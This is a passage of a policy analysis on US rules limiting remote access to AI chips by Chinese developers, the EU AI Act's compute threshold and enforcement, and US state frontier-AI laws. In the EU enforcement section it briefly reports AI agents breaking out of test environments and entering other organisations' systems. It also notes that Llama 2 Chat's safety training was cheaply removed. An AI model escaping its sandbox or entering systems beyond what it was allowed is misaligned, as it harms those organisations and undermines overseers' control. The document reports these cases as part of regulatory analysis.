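The first efforts aimed to identify the customers. In January 2021, at the end of Donald Trump's first term, an executive order told the Commerce Department to write know-your-customer rules for American cloud companies, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. In January 2024, the department proposed rules that would have required these companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

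The reporting duty would have given officials information they lacked, but it would not have stopped most Chinese developers from renting chips. The proposal also left out foreign-owned cloud companies that rented out their own hardware, including the owners of many of the new data centres in Southeast Asia.

In May 2025 the bureau warned suppliers about data centres that trained models for companies based in China. It treated such training as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A supplier who saw no sign of either use could still conclude that an ordinary commercial rental was lawful. The bureau stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule the same month.

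Customer checks returned in January 2026 as a condition for selling certain chips to China. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) required the company receiving the chips to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Licence applicants also had to list remote users in China and seven other countries. These conditions applied only to chips sold under that rule, so they did not cover B300s in Indonesia.

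Congress meanwhile considered giving the bureau explicit power over rentals. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the 2018 export control law to the remote use of controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it has not become law.

At the end of May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance confirming that chips for companies headquartered in China needed a licence wherever the chips were sent. The guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise followed the rules to stop using their chips. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had not defined a bona fide operator. A Malaysian company with a large Chinese tenant therefore could not be sure whether it qualified.

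### What the November rule requires

BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that unusual credit as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, but the bureau is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027.

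A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies from certain countries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of the chips those companies can access. The countries are China, Macau and 21 others under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. The bureau decides applications case by case.

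According to WilmerHale, the bureau applies the limit to all such customers of a data centre combined. Two Chinese companies renting 400 H100s each would therefore exceed it, although neither would do so alone. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites if those sites are "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a digital link is enough for sites to count as linked.

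#### Who counts as a Chinese customer

The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of the listed countries. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese, wherever its staff work. The rule's preamble, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), adds that a licence may be necessary if a customer from elsewhere trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Without this extension, a Chinese developer could avoid the rule by hiring a foreign contractor to rent the chips and run the training.

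Companies could also try to avoid the rule by moving their headquarters or spinning off a foreign business. To guard against this, the bureau expects data centres to check whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control a customer, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight reads this as a broad test.

#### Checks and records

Chip suppliers must obtain information about how the data centres they supply check their own customers, keep records of it and be able to show those records to the bureau. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Under the export rules, "knowledge" also includes awareness of a high probability of such use, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

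The duties continue after delivery. A data centre that begins with Japanese customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company needs a licence for that change, even if somebody else imported the chips. According to another article in The National Law Review (2026), suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this duty. This gives the data centre a reason to keep checking its customers, but the bureau still depends largely on companies' own records to learn of such changes.

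#### What the limit leaves out

The limit does not apply to chips inside the United States because they have not been exported. The National Law Review points out that the rule therefore still allows a Chinese company to rent computing power from an American data centre. Officials can inspect such a data centre far more easily than one in Malaysia, but the new rule itself does not let them refuse the customer.

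The rule also makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app. The supplier must report the arrangement, and the Chinese customer may not use the chips for anything else. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. The exception allows a large commercial use of AI chips, but checking compliance requires knowing what the customer is running as well as who the customer is.

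Users of open-weight models are mostly outside the limit too. A Thai company that downloads Kimi K3 and runs it for its own staff is not providing computing power to Moonshot.

#### Five countries and a February deadline

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. When reviewing applications, it will consider how well each country's export controls work and how far its authorities cooperate.

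Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need this licence if the supplier files monthly reports on the parties, products and quantities. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor. The American company still has to observe the limit on Chinese customers, because that part of the rule makes no exception for American operators.

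Governments in the region are also under pressure, because the bureau says it may impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These figures could help investigators compare what a company imported with what it is running, but they would not identify its tenants.

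Data centres that already had Chinese customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. VOA reports that the bureau's guidance, released on 1 December, gave the deadline as 17 February 2027. The duty applies to those providing a "significant volume" of computing power. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define this term and suggests that anything above 12,000,000 TPP probably counts. Operators who continue without a licence face "future export restrictions", which could mean a data centre loses its supply of new chips.

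The deadline also matters to lenders. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that a refused licence could reduce a data centre's revenue and the value of the hardware that secures its loans. Banks therefore have a reason to ask about Chinese tenants before they finance a project.

### How much computing the limit allows

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758. The limit is therefore equal to about 750 H100s, or fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. The National Law Review worked out how many of each it takes to exceed the limit:

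| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack, containing 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This limit is low by industry standards. In May 2025 the bureau had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. At the power use given earlier for a cluster of 20,000 H100s, 758 H100s would draw about one megawatt, not counting cooling and networking.

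Simple arithmetic shows what a developer could do with chips at the limit. Assume that each H100 performs 10^15 operations per second and that the training run achieves 40 percent of that speed:

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second

Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips would deliver

3 × 10^17 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 386 days. The largest Chinese runs, at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would take more than two years, and the model would be badly out of date by the end. But DeepSeek's V3, which used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have taken only about four months. The limit therefore rules out the largest runs on rented chips but still allows training as efficient as DeepSeek's.

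Moonshot wanted far more than this. It was looking for at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe, according to a CNBC report cited in *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026). If they were B200s, their combined TPP would be 288 million, or 24 times the limit. If we convert them to H100s by TPP and keep the 40 percent assumption, the cluster could complete 10^25 FLOP in about 16 days.

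A developer might instead rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, which the wording appears to allow. This would be useful for experiments and for running finished models, which are easy to divide between sites. It would be much less useful for a single large training run, because the chips constantly exchange results. Connecting the sites for such a run would probably make them linked data centres, so their chips would count together towards the limit.

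### The dispute over legal authority

The export control law of 2018 lets the government regulate the export and re-export of goods, software and technology, and their transfer within a foreign country. It is doubtful whether the law also covers the sale of computing time. WilmerHale says the new rule appears to expand the bureau's authority, because the rule regulates a service that foreign companies provide with chips they already own. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed a new law to regulate such services.

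The bureau can argue that it is still regulating the chips. Export rules have long allowed the government to refuse a shipment because of what the buyer will do with it, and they define a transfer within a country to include a change of end use. On this view, a data centre that takes on a large Chinese tenant has put its chips to a new use, so it needs permission even though no hardware has moved. Support for a bill doesn't prove that the bureau lacked this power, because an agency may want Congress to remove legal doubt even when it expects to win in court.

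The argument is strongest for new shipments, where the supplier knows the intended use before shipping. It is weaker for data centres already in operation. WilmerHale notes that the rule requires them to obtain licences within 90 days but does not identify which prohibition they would otherwise violate.

The preamble's claims about the past are the most open to challenge. According to the preamble, the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered cases in which a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that reading, companies that supplied chips for these data centres without a licence would have been breaking the law for up to three years, and the bureau advises them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about past deployments "contestable". Those assertions are hard to reconcile with the earlier cloud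 advice, and the guidance of May 2026 did not make clear to operators that this kind of rental was illegal.

Even if a court later rejected part of the rule, many companies would already have changed their plans. A supplier has to weigh the income from one customer against penalties and the possible loss of access to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* cites two people who said Moonshot had withdrawn from its Indonesian contract within days of the rule's announcement. These are early signs that the rule is restricting access, but the Indonesian cluster was not due to begin operating until 2027 at the earliest, so the cancellation did not take away any chips that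 Moonshot was already using.

### Reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

On 26 November, Reuters reported that the new restrictions threatened to delay the next models from two leading Chinese developers. Its report, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relies on anonymous sources familiar with the companies. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters.

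GLM-5.5, a model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), has roughly 3 trillion parameters. Two of these people said Z.ai had planned to release it in November, and one of them attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective measures against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

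GLM-5.5 was due in the same month that the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly have caused the initial delay, though it may lengthen it. On 23 November, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. If that is true, the delay to GLM-5.5 is a poor measure of how much capability Z.ai has lost.

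Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing power it trains its models on and prefers foreign suppliers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so another major model might follow around January 2027. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the gap between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if Moonshot lost all access to foreign computing power. The person estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027 and said that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall.

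That forecast assumes a complete cutoff, which the rule does not impose. Moonshot can still rent below the limit, and its suppliers can apply for licences. The bureau has not yet shown how strict it will be. The forecast could prove right if the bureau refuses nearly every application, but the effect could be small if it approves existing contracts.

Anti-distillation measures have also slowed Moonshot, according to Reuters' source. The company has reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta, as those from Anthropic and OpenAI have become harder to use. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the effect of anti-distillation measures would be felt sooner, in intermediate models, while limits on remote access would mainly affect the large training runs behind flagship releases.

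Moonshot has stepped up its search for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. The European search began before the rule, so the rule cannot fully explain it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for running models, although it also asked about training clusters. Moving a large cluster from Indonesia to Europe would avoid the five-country licence requirement but not the limit on Chinese customers, which applies in Europe as it does in Malaysia.

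### Why it is too early to measure the effect

By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for about two weeks. Data centres with existing Chinese customers had until February to obtain licences, so much of the rented capacity could still be in use. Large models also take months to train and refine, so much of the training for those released in the first weeks of 2027 will have used computing power that their developers obtained before the rule.

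The predictions of delay come from a few people whose names and interests are unknown. Employees may know a company's schedule better than outsiders do, but they can also misjudge it, and a developer may have reasons to exaggerate or play down its difficulties. Even accurate reports of a delay would not show how much of it was due to scarce chips rather than to the measures against distillation or ordinary engineering problems with a model of 3 trillion parameters.

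Licence decisions after February will give a first indication of how much rented capacity Chinese developers are losing. To estimate the effect on their models, researchers would also need to know the size and location of the next training runs. Developers may replace rented chips with domestic or smuggled ones, in which case they would lose less computing power overall than they lose in foreign data centres. The release date of Kimi K4 will be weaker evidence, because a delay until July would have several possible causes besides the rule, and a model released in January would have done most of its training before the rule could affect it.

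## The European Union's compute threshold and models from outside

The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to AI models available on its market, wherever they were trained, while the American rules try to control where chips go and who uses them. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. A Beijing company that trains on Huawei processors may be beyond the reach of American export controls, but it comes under the AI Act once it offers the model in Europe. If the company only posts the weights online and earns nothing in Europe, the Union has much less power over it.

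### What crossing the threshold triggers

The Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, intends to apply the Act, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

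Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. A provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their products, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data.

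Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Providers must test these models, including by looking for ways to misuse them, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks.

A model legally has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. The official text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026, keeps the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. It requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary, since a fixed threshold becomes less informative as training becomes more efficient. The amendments that took effect that day mainly postponed duties for "high-risk"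 AI systems, such as those used in hiring, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, the provider should estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run begins. The notification must give that estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it.

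DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, used only a third of the threshold amount, while the largest Chinese runs of 2026 used about twice the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold once Moonshot had trained it on about 16 trillion tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13

That is roughly as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. K3 is therefore probably above the threshold, but outsiders can't be sure without knowing how much text Moonshot used.

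### Exceptions above and below the threshold

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safeguards do not support the argument, because the Commission holds that the risk still exists and the provider must keep managing it. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

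This option could help developers who trail the leaders. The Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to rise as the best models improve, and it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A Chinese developer whose model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and was six months behind the American leaders might have a plausible case. Moonshot would have a weaker case for K3, which ranked first on a coding leaderboard.

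The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. Designation lets the Commission cover models like V3, whose performance was far better than its compute suggested. The threshold applies automatically, but designation requires the Commission to gather evidence and decide on each model separately.

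### What open-source developers are excused from

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies building on the model. Those based outside the Union also do not have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

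The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so it does not help the developers of the most capable open-weight models. A foreign startup that publishes a small model has few duties, but if it publishes one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it has the same duties as OpenAI unless it persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights along with information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires companies to obtain another licence once they exceed a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires this above 700 million monthly users. A licence may still include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

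Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026, is a better candidate for the exemption. Meta published it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

### Developers with no office in Europe

The Act covers any provider that places a model on the Union's market, whatever country the provider is in. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Selling access over the internet counts, and so does posting weights in a public repository from which people in the Union can download them. When weights are posted in a repository, the Commission's guidelines treat the developer, not the company that runs the repository, as the provider. A Chinese company that uploads its model to Hugging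 Face, an American site for sharing models, is therefore responsible for it under EU law.

Unless the open-source exemption applies, a foreign provider must first appoint an authorised representative in the Union, whom the authorities can contact and ask for documents. But the provider's staff, computers and money may remain abroad, which makes a penalty harder to enforce.

Under the guidelines, the Act also covers a model that a company keeps off the public market and uses internally, if that use is essential to a service it provides to others or affects the rights of people in the Union. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that in-house models are out of scope.

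A developer can also forbid the use of its model in the Union. If an American developer supplies a model to a company outside the Union, and that company builds it into a product for European customers, the developer is normally the model's provider under the Act. But if the developer has clearly excluded distribution and use in the Union, the company selling the product becomes the provider instead.

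If a developer formally excludes Europe, its business customers take over its duties, so the model still has a responsible provider. But a developer that ignores the Act without excluding Europe remains the provider, so businesses may face fewer duties if they build on its model than on one from a developer that tries to stay out of the European market.

### Fine-tuning a downloaded model

Companies often adapt an open-weight model to their own needs. Under the guidelines, a company that does this becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

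Imagine a company in Lisbon that downloads Llama 3.1 405B and fine-tunes all its parameters on one billion tokens of legal text. The limit is a third of Meta's training compute:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Using the formula from the first section, the fine-tuning takes

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

The company is at about one five-thousandth of the limit, so it does not become the provider of a general-purpose model, although other parts of the Act may apply to the legal product it sells. To exceed the limit, it would have to train on more than 5.2 trillion tokens, a third as many as Meta used. At the 2024 rental prices Sastry and colleagues gave, the compute would cost at least $13 million.

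If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, it applies a fixed limit. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP. A company above the limit generally has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, so the company must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties.

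The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach the one-third limit. The Commission chose a relative limit to treat large and small models alike, since fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It also expects companies to use more compute for modifications in future.

However, a dangerous modification can take very little compute. Removing Llama 2 Chat's safety training, for example, cost $200. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant, but it would first have to learn of the change and find the person who made it. Otherwise, nearly everyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model will have no provider duties for it, and the original developer may be in a country where the Commission has little power to enforce the developer's duties.

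### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Union published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers comply. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still meet the Act's duties and demonstrate compliance in some other way.

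The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025, so it needs another way to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, criticised the Union's approach to regulation. Meta still had not signed in October 2026, when it released the open-weight model Muse Spark Open, according to TechCentral.ie. The Dutch company Nebius hosts the model. Meta kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed, citing security and performance.

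No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025, and none is among the examples Arab48 gave in October 2026. Chinese model developers also did not sign a separate code on marking AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). Meta did sign that code. The essay suggests that signing might expose Chinese developers to restrictions from Beijing on exporting advanced weights, while not signing could raise their compliance costs in Europe.

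### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate a model even before its release, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can also fine a provider for withholding information or obstructing an evaluation, according to *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026). Providers of models already on the market in August 2025, such as DeepSeek's V3 and Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

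*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman who said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He was responding to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

The AI Office began with requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they went out on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests concerned security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release, and others concerned copyright and missing summaries of training data.

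Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about twenty others received the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than thirty companies received the copyright questions alone. Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not name, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

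By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than thirty companies, according to Arab48. That is close to the number of requests Virkkunen gave, so at least some of the Chinese companies probably answered. Their replies are not public, and answering a letter is much easier than testing a model or changing how it is released.

On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents their agents had caused and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In her view, the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission therefore lacked complete information even about developers that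 cooperated with it.

Virkkunen said investigations were possible but did not announce any. The requests for information are the only publicly known enforcement step against a Chinese provider, and the Commission has not announced a fine or a market restriction against any provider of open weights. Critics in Europe complained in October about the pace of enforcement and the resources for it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

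### Does the size of the market make outsiders comply?

The usual argument for the Act's influence abroad is that companies will follow EU rules to keep their European customers. American developers' behaviour supports this. OpenAI and Google promised to follow the new rules and signed the Code, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents to a foreign regulator. Even xAI accepted part of the Code. Meta rejected the Code and stayed in the market, but it is still subject to the Act and has European revenue to lose.

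The argument also applies to some Chinese companies. According to Huxiu, Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software as part of a wider partnership with Alibaba's cloud business. Alibaba therefore has European sales to protect, and a customer as large as Siemens can insist on documentation before signing a contract.

A startup that only posts weights, by contrast, may earn nothing from European users, so it would lose little if it were shut out of the market. A fine of up to €15 million could be serious for a small company, but the Commission might struggle to collect it from one without European assets. European users may also be unwilling to give up the models. Floxy, an Estonian company cited by Huxiu, cut its costs by about 92 percent after moving to DeepSeek-V3.

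If an open-weight model were ordered withdrawn, repositories and cloud companies with European business would probably stop offering it, and large companies might avoid it for legal reasons. But the order would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

Open weights do make it easier for regulators to test models. The Commission's Joint Research Centre and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, are testing Chinese open-weight models, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The research centre runs them on its own secure computers without negotiating special access with their developers. By contrast, ENISA waited more than three months for Anthropic's closed Mythos model after the company proposed giving it access in May. Officials could use such tests as evidence for designating a model, even if its developer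 did not respond to them.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos everywhere because it was so good at finding security flaws, and limits imposed by the White House complicated the talks with ENISA, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA eventually received Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. Mythos is therefore not a good example of a developer keeping a model out of Europe to avoid the Act's duties, as the Act's critics might expect developers to do.

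Other European laws may be more of an obstacle than the compute threshold. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports on research that attributes slower launches to privacy law. In a clearer case of withholding, Meta's 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images granted no rights to people living in the Union or companies based there. Meta had complained of unpredictable European regulation, but its main dispute with regulators at the time was over using personal data for training.

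Meta's licence still let Europeans use products that others had built with those models. It would therefore probably fail the Commission's later test for excluding Europe, which also requires a developer to rule out such products. European companies that respected the licence lost access to the models, but those willing to ignore it could still use a copy.

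## American state laws and developers below the line

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of the largest AI models. All three laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the European threshold. Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in 2026, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring. Nearly all developers are therefore below the states' threshold, and as training becomes more efficient, they can build models that would once have needed enough compute to exceed it.

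### Where the number came from

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Dean Ball, a policy writer and critic of compute thresholds, called the order a plausible first draft. He thought its basic aim was to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government about their plans, and that a rough threshold was good enough for that.

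California's legislature used the same number in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that in its later versions also required a training run to cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, asking whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation at all, or whether the state should evaluate a system's actual risks. But in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold at 10^26. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) describes SB 53 as mainly a transparency and reporting law.

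### Two tests and two sets of duties

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two tests.

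When it releases a model, every frontier developer must publish a short report that covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

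Large developers have to do much more. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, decide whether to release a model, and protect unreleased weights. They also have to publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new model and normally report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally.

The company writes its own framework, however, and can weaken it. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer that wanted to drop a safeguard because a rival had released a similar model without one could apparently do so lawfully, as long as it explained the decision.

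| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must register | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

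Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes that reporting deadlines differ. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and must be able to see unredacted documents. The audit covers compliance with the law and the company's framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes on the bill of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

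New York began with a stricter law. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered smaller models distilled from frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million. Pozza, Scott and White report that the governor signed an amended version, which she had negotiated with lawmakers, on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

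### Three developers under the same laws

Large American laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have billions of dollars in revenue, so they owe the full set of duties once they train a model above 10^26 operations. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation, $3 million, would be 0.6 percent of revenue for a company that earned $500 million, and a much smaller share for these laboratories. Revenue alone does not bring a company under these laws. Meta earned far more than $500 million in 2024, but it would have had no duties under them if its largest model had been Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

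A start-up that has raised several billion dollars might train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earn $50 million a year. It would be a frontier developer, so it would have to publish the short report and disclose incidents. But the penalties in the table apply only to large developers, so a state's attorney general could not use them against the start-up for ignoring these duties. In California, employees who assess safety risks could still sue if the start-up retaliated against them for raising concerns.

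New York's original law would probably have treated this start-up as a large developer, because its training run would have cost at least $200 million at the 2024 rental price that Sastry and colleagues gave. Under the revenue test, the start-up becomes a large developer only in the calendar year after its revenue passes $500 million. A fast-growing company could therefore release a leading model well before the heavier duties applied to it.

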